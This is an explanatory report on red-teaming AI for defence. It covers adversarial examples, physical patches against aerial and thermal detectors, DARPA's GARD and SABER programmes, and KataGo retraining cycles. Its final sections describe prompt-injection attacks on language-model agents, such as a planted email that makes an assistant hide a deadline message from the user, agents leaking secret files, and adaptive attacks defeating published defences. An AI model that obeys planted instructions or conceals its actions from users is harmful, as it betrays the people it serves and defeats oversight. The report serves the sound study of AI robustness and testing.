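By 2020, nearly all developers of new defences tested them with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 such defences accepted at three leading conferences and got around every one. Under attack, most were no more accurate than an undefended model. The team did not pick the defences for being easy to break, but they did pick them to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of the failure rate for all defences.

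Many of the developers had reused an adaptive attack that beat an older defence, without redesigning it for their own. Others left part of the defence out of the attack's calculations, stopped after too few steps, or aimed the attack at a quantity that could rise without the model making an error. Some trained their models on a weak attack, which left them less robust than ordinary adversarial training would have. In most cases, a simpler attack aimed at the one or two parts of the defence that mattered would have exposed the weakness.

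Tramèr and his co-authors concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. That conclusion may no longer hold, since AI agents can now write and revise attack code. Even so, a failed attack may mean either that the model is robust or that the attacker did poor work. Developers who want their defence to succeed have little reason to investigate the second possibility, but an independent red team does have a reason.

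### DARPA's GARD programme

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) invited researchers to join a four-year programme. DARPA described the field as increasingly pessimistic about whether defenders could keep up. The programme aimed to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, build defences against whole classes of attack, and improve testing by evaluating those defences in realistic scenarios. It covered still images, video and sound, and both evasion and data poisoning.

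DARPA planned to score each defence with two ratios:

figure of merit = (M − P)/(N − P)

improvement over the baseline = (M − P)/(B − P)

N is the model's accuracy when it is not attacked. Under attack, its accuracy is P with no defence, M with the new defence, and B with a standard defence, such as the one by Mądry and his co-authors. For images, the target for the figure of merit rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.95 in the last, and the target for improvement over the baseline rose from 1.3 to 3.

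The CIFAR-10 results show how ambitious these targets were. If N is 96 per cent, P is zero and M is the record of 75.3 per cent, the figure of merit is 0.78. Reaching 0.95 would require a robust accuracy of 91 per cent, slightly above the level where Bartoldson and his co-authors expect progress to stop. An improvement of 3 would mean tripling the baseline of 46 per cent to 138 per cent, which is impossible. That target could make sense only for harder tasks, where the standard defence performs badly. GARD did use larger images than CIFAR-10, and its scenarios varied in how much the attacker knew.

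GARD's evaluators relied on published attacks, which they could adapt to each scenario. DARPA did not want the research teams to invent new ones. Using published attacks made the results easier to compare, but a defence that withstands all of them may still fail against an attack designed for it, as the 13 defences did.

The programme's test tools are probably its most durable products. DARPA (2021) announced that researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google had made them public. Armory is a platform on which researchers can test a defence against known attacks in a set scenario, then change the scenario and test again. It takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD and covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and inference about training data. Google supplied deliberately broken defences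 so that evaluators could practise finding the faults.

In March 2024, Matt Turek of DARPA said the agency had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for military use, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. DARPA had requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, as the work was ending. Turek called the new defences state of the art compared with other defences, but this doesn't show whether they met the 2019 targets.

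The toolbox remains useful to testers, and the HEART Library's robustness-testing toolkit extends it. But tools by themselves did not give the Pentagon a red team for AI, and DARPA set out to build one through SABER in 2025.

### From everyday photographs to military images

DARPA regarded GARD as basic research and excluded military datasets and attacks on military systems from it. The public leaderboards also use photographs of everyday things, such as frogs, ships and dogs. Their scores are a poor guide to how much hardening would help a detector that works with overhead images of vehicles a few dozen pixels long, or with infrared or radar images.

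Results on medical images, another specialised kind, suggest that a hardening method may not carry over from one kind of image to another. *SORA* (2026) tested a one-step method that takes little computation on a selection of ImageNet photographs and on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images. The method kept 15.5 per cent robust accuracy on the photographs but only 1.9 per cent on the medical images. A newer method kept 35.5 per cent on the same medical images with the same type of network, so they could be defended better than the older method managed.

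The permitted set S also needs a new definition for other sensors. Brightness in an infrared image represents heat. If a camera spreads a range of 40 degrees over its 256 brightness levels, a change of eight levels corresponds to about 1.3 degrees. A vehicle's crew could cause a larger change by parking in the shade or covering a warm engine. Training against such small changes might protect the model from an intruder who alters images on the data link, but not from a crew that covers its engine with an insulating blanket.

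Armed forces therefore have to repeat the experiments on their own images, with new attacks designed against the hardened model and separate scores for each type of terrain.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining in Go

All these experiments test a single round of hardening. Military testers hope that repeated rounds will gradually eliminate the attacks that work. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human.

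Earlier researchers had trained an attacking program that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games. The program would lose to amateurs, but it exploits a specific weakness in KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until it is too late. The attacker had grey-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the weights or calculate gradients. It learned by playing many games against a frozen copy of KataGo.

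Tseng and his co-authors studied three defences. KataGo's developer had begun using one in December 2022, when he added hand-written examples of the ring attack to a small share of the program's training games. The resulting versions defended well against the original attacker. The researchers then trained new attackers against them. After the developer added positions from those attacks in February 2024, the researchers trained another attacker against the updated program.

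The team ran the whole cycle themselves for the next defence. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker in 18 per cent of its games and against itself in the rest, until its results stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the new KataGo until it won most games or used up its computing budget. At the end, the team also trained an attacker that had not taken part in the nine rounds.

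The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the blind spot came from the network's design. The team trained the new program from scratch, and it reached the level of top human players.

KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, so the win rates depend on how much it searches. It is already superhuman with 64 positions per move.

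| Defended program | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original KataGo) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written examples, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| More examples, May 2024 | Another new ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
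| Nine rounds of retraining | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining protected KataGo against the attacks it had trained on. Each new version soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it had trained on, and the final version also beat all the earlier attackers. A test that replayed only old attacks would have shown almost complete success. Yet the fresh attacker won 81 per cent of its games at 512 positions, with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program.

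Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different shape or different stones inside it. People find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings instead of the general danger. The attack without a ring exploited a different fault, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, as if it could then recapture, but a rule against repeating positions prevented this.

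The defences still made attacks take more computing power. Against the program with nine rounds of training, the fresh attacker's success rate fell almost to zero when KataGo searched eight times as many positions, though the ninth-round attacker kept winning even at much higher levels of search. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them. This suggests that in military testing, the red team's work rather than retraining will limit how fast the cycle can improve a model. Tseng and his co-authors think that faster ways of finding varied attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

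### How far the Go results carry over

Tseng and his co-authors chose Go because robustness should be easier to achieve there than in most practical uses. The rules allow only a limited set of moves, the program already plays far better than people, and it is trained solely to play well against a hostile opponent. They argue that if hardening fails there, it will probably be even more difficult in open-ended settings. A drone's detector, for example, has to cope with weather, terrain and an enemy who can cover a tank with almost anything.

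But the Go attacker also had advantages that an enemy might lack. It could play any number of games against a copy that never changed, and it learned the outcome of each one. The fresh attacker needed the equivalent of 500 days on a single graphics processor, or five days on a hundred processors, to win 60 per cent of its games at 256 positions. An enemy who has not captured a drone and copied its model gets few trials and may never learn whether the detector spotted his tank. Defenders can make such a copy less useful by replacing the model often, provided that the new version doesn't share the old one's weaknesses.

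The cause of KataGo's blind spot may not carry over to detectors either. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the team suspects that the cause is training by self-play, where an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. Image detectors learn from labelled pictures, but many military agents learn by trial and error in simulation, as the X-62A's largely did. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in simulations with several agents. Retraining the victims helped against unchanged attackers, but the protection collapsed once the attackers had retrained and changed in number.

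## Physical trials and military field exercises

Outdoors, an attacker has to print or build something, place it where a sensor will pick it up, and get enough of the pattern through to the model. The attackers in the Go experiments avoided these steps by sending their moves directly to the program, and most attacks on image models avoid them by starting with an edited image file. Researchers have tested physical attacks with printed card, cars and boards of small lamps, usually at short range and against detectors they had chosen themselves. In 2025, DARPA set out to run such trials on military vehicles.

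### A thousand photographs of printed patches

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) measured how much of an attack's effect remains after printing. The team worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They calculated 60 patches, each meant to make one of three widely used detectors report something that wasn't there, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. As with the toy turtle, they averaged over many rotations and sizes.

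The researchers first pasted each patch digitally into 15 ordinary pictures. They then printed the patches, about 25 centimetres across, on matte card and gave them to 20 volunteers. In the summer of 2019, the volunteers took 1,011 mobile phone photographs of the patches in public places, indoors and outdoors. An attack counted as targeted if the detector reported the intended object where the patch was, with a confidence above 0.3. A broader count included any false object reported in the same place.

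| Patch designed for | Detector tested | Intended object, edited pictures | Intended object, photographs | Any false object, edited pictures | Any false object, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | 37% | 5% | 84% | 34% |
| RetinaNet | RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |
| SSD | SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| SSD | Faster R-CNN | 8% | 14% | 71% | 39% |

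With white-box access, the attacks kept between a thirteenth and a third of their targeted success when the patches were printed and photographed. Part of that drop came from patch size rather than printing or lighting. The patches filled 5 to 25 per cent of the edited pictures but only about 2 per cent of a typical photograph, and larger patches work better. The table therefore overstates how much printing alone weakens the attacks. It may still reflect field conditions, where the drone's operator decides how close to fly and therefore how large the patch appears.

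The two right-hand columns also need some caution. Detectors often reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. They might also report a plain coloured square as a kite, so the targeted figures are better evidence that the calculated pattern caused the effect.

In the last row, patches designed for SSD unexpectedly fooled Faster R-CNN more often than they fooled SSD, and more often in photographs than in edited pictures. Image size probably explains part of this. The standard version of SSD shrinks every picture to 300 by 300 pixels, so a patch filling 2 per cent of the picture is only about 42 pixels wide. SSD is also poor at finding small real objects, so the patches' low success rate against it is no reason to prefer it.

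Success rates per photograph can mislead when a drone films continuously. If a patch creates a false target in 17 per cent of independent views, the chance of at least one false target in ten views is about 84 per cent. Hiding something is harder, because the detector has to miss it every time. A tarpaulin that hides an object in 70 per cent of independent views would hide it in all ten only about 3 per cent of the time. Successive video frames are far from independent, so the real figures lie between these and the single-view rates. Software that waits for several detections in a row before raising an alert would reduce false alerts but make hiding easier.

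A patch that works outdoors is usually conspicuous, so defenders can also try to detect the patch itself. Braunegg and colleagues trained a separate detector on pictures with pasted-in patches, and it flagged the printed ones with high precision. They doubt that this will be enough in the long run, since new attacks may look different. They also had some success with methods that flag anything unusual. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later outlined every patch in the collection pixel by pixel and used the photographs to test a defence that finds a patch and removes it before the object detector runs.

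### Where the pattern gets lost

The MITRE photographs provide little evidence about patches seen at steep angles. Annotators judged only 1.5 per cent of them, about 15 pictures, to show the patch at more than 45 degrees from head-on. A reconnaissance drone often views its target from a much worse angle and from much further away.

Distance limits how much detail the camera can record. The width of ground that one pixel covers is

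g = d·p/f

where d is the distance, p the width of a pixel on the sensor and f the focal length of the lens. With pixels of 3 micrometres and a 9-millimetre lens, a pixel covers 20 centimetres at 600 metres. Stripes 10 centimetres wide then merge into one average colour, whatever the computer had calculated. The attacker can print broader stripes, but this leaves less to work with. A tarpaulin of 7 by 3.5 metres fills about 610 pixels at 600 metres and about 150 at 1,200. Calculated attacks draw their strength from adding up many small contributions, so each loss of pixels weakens them.

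A flat print also looks shorter along one direction when the camera views it at a slant. Its apparent length in that direction is its true length multiplied by the cosine of the viewing angle, measured from head-on. From a drone 100 metres up and 400 metres away along the ground, the viewing angle to a print lying flat on a tank's roof is 76 degrees, so the print appears at about a quarter of its true length.

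Haze reduces contrast by scattering light into the camera. The share of contrast left at distance d is roughly e^(−3.9d/V), where V is the visibility, the distance at which people can just make out a dark object. At 600 metres, about 63 per cent of the contrast is left if visibility is 5 kilometres, and 31 per cent if it is 2 kilometres. With 2-kilometre visibility, the imaginary tarpaulin that changed each colour value by 0.3 would change it by only about 0.09. The camera then adjusts exposure and colour balance to the whole scene, and video compression discards fine detail first to save bandwidth.

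Attackers can simulate these conditions when they calculate the pattern, if they know roughly which camera the drone carries and how it will fly. The same conditions also make uncovered tanks harder to detect. At 1,200 metres the tank in this example is 17 pixels long, and the detector may miss it even without the pattern. Testers therefore need to include uncovered vehicles at every distance and in all weather, or they will attribute misses caused by haze to the pattern.

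### Printed patches seen from the air

Most physical trials have used cameras close to the ground. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) cites two earlier teams that had designed patches for aerial images but had not printed them. The attack in the 2021 paper was meant to hide every car in a chosen area from an overhead car detector. The researchers generated patches on a computer, printed them, and laid them either on car roofs or on the ground around the cars.

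Patches on the ground do not alter the vehicle and can be larger than its roof. *CBA* (2023) extends this approach with patterns that cover only the background around a parked aircraft, on the theory that detectors rely partly on context. Its physical tests used scale models, which reproduce the geometry of an airfield seen from above but not the effect of imaging through a kilometre of hazy air. Its survey of the field describes physical attacks on aerial detectors as "somewhat scarce".

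The newest trial, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), tests one set of patches digitally and then as printed copies filmed from the air. The researchers trained the target detector on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and then adapted it with Cars Overhead With Context, a public set of aerial pictures. One pixel in that set covers about 15 centimetres, so a car is roughly 30 pixels long. Many military detectors are probably built in a similar way, by adapting a public model with specialised images. Seven years after the MITRE volunteers took their photographs, the study describes the effectiveness of physical attacks on aerial imagery as "relatively underexplored".

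These trials show that a printed pattern can impair an overhead detector. But the attackers knew their target well, had time to arrange the scene, and faced no defender who might move the drone, change the model or send a patrol to look.

### Heat and laser light

Printed colour has little effect on a thermal camera, but heat sources can also form an adversarial pattern. In *Fooling Thermal Infrared Pedestrian Detectors in Real World Using Small Bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) had people carry a board fitted with small lamps at calculated positions. On edited images, the pattern lowered the detector's average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms, by 64 per cent, while a blank board of the same size lowered it by 30 per cent. In real videos, the drops were 34 and 15 per cent.

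The blank board makes this one of the more informative physical trials. The pattern's own effect fell from about 34 points in digital tests to 20 in the videos, so more than half of it remained. But nearly half of the board's total effect in the videos came simply from its being in front of a person.

Adding lidar does not automatically solve the problem. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated small changes to the shape of objects such as traffic cones so that a driving system using both sensors would miss them. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in computer tests on driving scenes, and the team also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real sensors. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the laser measurement, unlike a printed colour. Nobody has published a comparable result against the five kinds of sensor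 that a military ground vehicle may carry.

### RAND's case that the danger is overstated

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), RAND Corporation researchers led by Li Ang Zhang examined whether an enemy could use adversarial attacks to hide objects from the Pentagon's models. They concluded that many such attacks are infeasible to design and deploy because the attacker needs to know too much about the model and the means of delivery are often impractical. They also found that ordinary ways of hiding things are frequently cheaper, easier and more effective. In their view, these attacks pose less risk to military systems than academic research implies, and careful design can reduce that risk further.

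The argument about knowledge is only partly correct. Patches are much less effective when the attacker guesses the wrong model design. Those made for Faster R-CNN caused RetinaNet to detect the intended object in 5 per cent of photographs, and SSD in none. But an enemy who knows which public model the developers adapted has a much better starting point, and armed forces now routinely adapt public models. AI agents that can write and revise attack code also reduce the number of specialists an enemy needs.

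Later trials suggest that adversarial patches are easier to deliver than RAND thought. Several teams have printed patterns and placed them around vehicles using modest resources. Attacks that require editing the pixels in a drone's video link remain as impractical as RAND thought, unless the enemy has already broken into the link.

RAND's comparison with ordinary camouflage is the hardest part of its argument to answer. If a plain board is nearly half as effective as one with a calculated pattern, and a net or a barn is more effective, a commander with limited time should probably order nets. No published field trial has compared a calculated pattern with good conventional camouflage of the same cost against a military detector. But if ordinary camouflage defeats the model, the model is still failing, and testers need to find out when. RAND's argument is therefore a reason for red teams to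 test a wider range of methods, not a reason to trust the detector more.

Zhang's team also looked only at hiding objects. The economics could be quite different for an enemy who wants to stall a convoy or make its opponent waste missiles, because a vehicle may slow down for an obstacle that isn't there and a false target needs to succeed only once.

DARPA interprets much the same evidence differently. According to its *SABER* programme web page, nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks are "largely unknown". RAND's low estimate seems more likely to be right at present about hiding vehicles from an overhead camera. For all other attacks, "unknown" is more accurate, and field exercises are the way to measure the risks.

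### The idea behind SABER

SABER's hypothesis, which Bastian presented to prospective contractors in March 2025, is that a red team combining the latest physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic-warfare techniques can assess AI-enabled battlefield systems more effectively than a team without them. DARPA abbreviates this combination of techniques to PACE.

Each kind of attack can make up for a weakness in the others. Intruders on a network can copy a model's weights, which lets attackers calculate a patch's design instead of guessing at it. Bastian suggests printing the patch on glare-resistant material that reproduces colours accurately, and designing it so that troops can put it up quickly under threat. Emissions directed at a sensor could degrade its data as the vehicle reaches the patch.

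Bastian's call for proposals treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what the attacks could achieve in practice. That is reasonable for a single patch, although the SSD patches showed that single patches don't always do worse outdoors. It may be wrong for combinations of attacks, because an attack that fails alone could succeed once jamming has disabled a sensor that would have exposed it.

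The contractors supply and integrate the techniques. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centres, plans the attacks, carries them out and measures the damage. Other research groups act as the defending side and provide the vehicles and drones. DARPA eventually wants a software agent that takes a description of a system and recommends which techniques to use against it, so that later red teams do not have to choose at random. According to Bastian, the Pentagon had neither a testing ground for such work nor proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams in March 2025.

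### Two exercises of nine months

SABER runs for 24 months. The first four months are for preparation, the next 18 are for two nine-month exercises, and the last two are for writing up methods and lessons. Each exercise has four experiments, held in its first, third, sixth and ninth months, and DARPA expects each experiment to last at least seven days.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
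| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Red team's aim | Lower its average speed on the way to a goal | Make reconnaissance and strike missions fail |
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Planned location | Seattle area | West Point, New York |
| Sensors | Optical, thermal, satellite positioning, lidar, radar | Optical, possibly thermal |
| Light | Daylight and the vehicle's own lights | Surrounding light only |
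| Movement | Along the ground, on fairly predictable paths | In three dimensions, with an approach from any direction |

In the first of each exercise's four experiments, the red team sets a baseline using only existing tools. In the other three, it adds the contractors' new techniques, and DARPA expects the team's score, which combines damage, time and cost, to rise each time. A rising score would not by itself show that the new techniques caused the improvement, because the plan has no second red team that works without them. The improvement could also come from nine months of practice against the same vehicle.

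The ground vehicle's predictable path makes it easier to decide where to put a patch, but its extra sensors make the patch less likely to work. A patch is harder to place for the drone, whose path is less predictable, but more likely to work because the drone has fewer sensors. Bastian argues that methods that work on two such different systems should also work on new ones. Two systems are a small sample for that conclusion, and they differ in so many ways that a large difference in results would be hard to explain.

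A week also gives testers little time to measure rare events. Suppose a drone team flies eight missions a day for seven days and divides the 56 missions equally among four levels of access, so that each level gets 14. If an attack fails in all 14, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that it succeeds less than about 19 per cent of the time. They would need far fewer runs to detect an attack that halves a vehicle's speed, which may be one reason to begin with the ground vehicle.

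In a published question to DARPA, one contractor assumed that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, the agency's off-road autonomy programme, and DARPA's answer neither confirmed nor denied it. RACER would be a demanding target because, according to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), its software drives off-road without satellite positioning, predicts ground it cannot yet see, and becomes more cautious when the evidence is unclear. In November 2025, soldiers used RACER vehicles for long-range reconnaissance as part of the opposing force in a live exercise at the National Training Center in California. DARPA's account mentions no attempt by the other side to mislead the vehicles' perception.

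Such caution could itself be a weakness if the enemy wants to slow the vehicle down, because the red team would only have to make the ground look doubtful. RACER's developers can also retrain a model for new terrain in a day, where earlier systems took weeks. That would speed up repairs, but an enemy who stages scenes to poison the next version would also have less time to wait for it.

### What the red team is told

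The red team starts without passwords or model weights but receives some general information about the system. DARPA will vary the amount to see how much difference access makes. The agency has also promised white-box experiments but has not explained how they fit with withholding the weights. The organisers may hand over the weights in some runs, or they may count the red team as having white-box access once it has stolen them.

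This variation may be the most useful part of the design. If white-box attacks halve the vehicle's speed and hidden-box attacks barely affect it, commanders learn that keeping the weights secret gives a great deal of protection. If both do similar damage, secrecy gives little protection, and the money should be spent on sensors or training. The comparison would also be the first direct test of RAND's argument about knowledge on military equipment.

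The red team will learn from each assessment, but without any exchange with the defenders. Similarly, an enemy would see a vehicle slow down or drive on but would not be told why. DARPA plans for systems that operate independently of one another, so the standard exercises do not include swarms.

### What SABER leaves out

SABER excludes generative models, which keeps the exercises manageable, but none of the results will apply to the headquarters' summariser. They also won't cover a vehicle that takes spoken orders through a language model, even if it has the same cameras and lidar as a tested vehicle.

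When a contractor asked whether DARPA's SABER programme also covered defence, the agency answered that it was interested in vulnerability assessment "but is not interested in defense". The red team will share feedback with the defenders, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. SABER funds the attack and measurement stages of a full test cycle and leaves the repair and the second attack to others.

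Many defences have looked good until someone designed an attack specifically for them. A vehicle's developers may well use the feedback to retrain their model between experiments, and the next week in the field would show whether the old attacks still work. But DARPA has set no target for this, and a better defence would lower the score it uses to judge the red team. If developers do change the model during an exercise, the organisers will have to record exactly when. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether attacks are failing because they are weaker or because the model is stronger.

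The plan for handing on SABER's work is more encouraging, because the organisations involved could connect its attacks to programmes that do have money for repairs. DARPA names the Pentagon's operational testing office, an Army programme office for simulation and training, and US Cyber Command as intended recipients. SIGNAL Media also lists the National Security Agency as a partner.

### Contracts but no public results

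DARPA had planned to begin in November 2025, but the first known contract, awarded to BAE Systems, started on 1 February 2026. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists 51 bids for it and an end date of 31 January 2028. Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). With Kitware's award in May, the announced contracts come to about $12.6 million. Kitware is responsible for physical attacks and is working with Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems.

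If the 24 months run from the start of BAE's contract, the ground-vehicle experiments fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone experiments fall between March and November 2027. Three of the eight experiments would have taken place by early December 2026. Since Kitware joined later, the actual schedule may run some months later.

DARPA had published no results from any SABER experiment by December 2026. Participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance and must get the agency's approval to publish anything, so readers cannot infer from the lack of published results whether the attacks worked. The public may eventually learn that the red team met its targets, but not which attacks slowed the vehicle or by how much.

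## Red-team exercises on language models and AI agents

Researchers can attack a language model far more often than a vehicle because they need accounts and time instead of a test range. Public competitions have recorded hundreds of thousands of attempts, while a week of drone flights might allow a few dozen. Most of the results concern civilian products, but they matter to armed forces because militaries now use many of the same commercial models and neither SABER nor Manual 5000.101 covers generative AI.

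### The Pentagon's medical chatbot exercise

In January 2025 the Pentagon announced the results of an exercise on medical language models. Its Chief Digital and AI Office organised the exercise with military health agencies, and the technology non-profit Humane Intelligence conducted it. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three popular models on summarising clinical notes and advising users as a chatbot. They found more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases", according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services*.

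Participants averaged about four findings each, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many attempts they made. If each sent 20 requests, one in five exposed a possible problem, but if each sent 400, only one in a hundred did. The published accounts give neither the number of attempts nor severity ratings. A summary that omits a drug allergy, which could kill a patient, would count the same as a clumsy remark about a patient's age, which might only annoy them. Several participants may also have reported the same fault.

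For the same reasons, the total can't show whether a later model is safer. A second exercise with more persistent participants could produce more findings even if the model were better. The office planned to turn the results into datasets for testing future products, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. If testers put the same requests to every new model, they get a rate they can compare across models. The choice of participants was also sensible, because a security specialist might not notice a wrong dosage. Similarly, it may take an experienced intelligence analyst to notice that a summary has left out the one important report.

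### Competitions with a known number of attempts

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions and records every attempt. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents built on 22 leading models in 44 simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

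Participants could write to an agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read, such as a log entry. Planted instructions succeeded in 27.1 per cent of user sessions and direct ones in 5.7 per cent. The gap was wider for actions that the agent's rules prohibited, at 36.8 against 4.2 per cent. The success rate across all attempts was 3.4 per cent, presumably lower because it counts single attempts instead of sessions.

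The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. A single try made the models break their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours tested, and ten tries were enough for nearly all behaviours on most models. These rates apply to a well-prepared enemy, because all of the attacks had worked before.

A later competition also required attacks to be hidden from the user. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its answer gave no hint of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant for any urgent emails, and text planted in a marketing email tells the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out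 of its summary.

Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time. In practice, the chances varied widely between scenarios. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and never in the other 24, although they made more than 300 attempts per scenario on average. A military tester would learn more from a list of the scenarios in which attacks succeeded than from the overall rate.

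The attackers could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is more than an enemy would usually know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

When they replayed successful attacks on other models, the results were less reassuring for a headquarters that relies on keeping its model out of attackers' reach. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A hidden-box attacker can therefore practise on the most resistant publicly available model and have a fair chance of success against a different one. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in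 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Newer versions of a model can be much harder to attack. The same attacks succeeded 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, with new scenarios and current models.

### Why tools raise the stakes

As long as the headquarters' summariser has no tools, a planted sentence can only distort the summary. If the developers then let the model search the headquarters' databases for background, the planted sentence can also influence what it looks up, and secret files enter the same stream of text as the enemy's words. If they also let it send finished summaries to neighbouring units, the planted sentence could make it send a secret file to an outside address, possibly before an analyst has opened the summary. If agents in the other units read what it sends, the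 instruction may spread to them too.

Enemy text can cause an agent to leak secrets only if the agent has access to them and can send information out. Human supervision also becomes harder as agents do more. Most systems record each tool an agent has used, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

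In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences for language models, as Tramèr and colleagues had done for image models. Most of these defences had been reported to keep attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from extracting forbidden content.

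The automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed attack texts, ran them against the defended model, scored the results and used the scores to write better texts. Gradient-based methods were unreliable, because an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but not a word. Having a language model rewrite the most promising texts worked better. More than 500 people also attacked defences in an online competition.

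| Repair | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching) | Marks trusted text or repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Further training (MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Input filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor) | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| Input filter (PIGuard) | As above | 71% |
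| Hidden check (MELON) | Runs the task again with a harmless request and compares the tools used | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Added instructions had held the success rate of a benchmark's fixed attacks to as little as 1 per cent, and MetaSecAlign had held it to 2 per cent. The adaptive attacks succeeded largely because they looked like routine office business. One claimed that company policy required the agent to delete a tracking file whenever it moved a meeting. A filter strict enough to catch such a note would also block many honest ones, which would be a particular problem in a headquarters, where genuine reports are full of instructions to forward, delete or withhold something.

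On selected defences and scenarios, the automated attack succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Testers relying on the automated attack alone would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses.

The percentages come from attackers who had plenty of computing power and could refine each text over many tries, so they cannot be compared with the per-attempt rates from the competitions. The tests also differed between defences, so small differences in the table are meaningless.

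### Injection rates of current models

Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed set of attacks had failed for image models too, and that real gains came only when developers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI has since applied this idea to language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model, trained through self-play, that searches for weaknesses so that developers can fix them before release. The Go experiments used a similar cycle, and a new attacker could still beat the hardened program. The most informative test of OpenAI's models would likewise use an attacker that had no part in their training.

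Developers report low attack success rates for their latest models. In October 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99 per cent against direct prompt injection and 97.13 per cent against injection through outside material, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark. In coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, the company reported that adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.41 per cent, down from 2.09 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 (Digital Applied, 2026).

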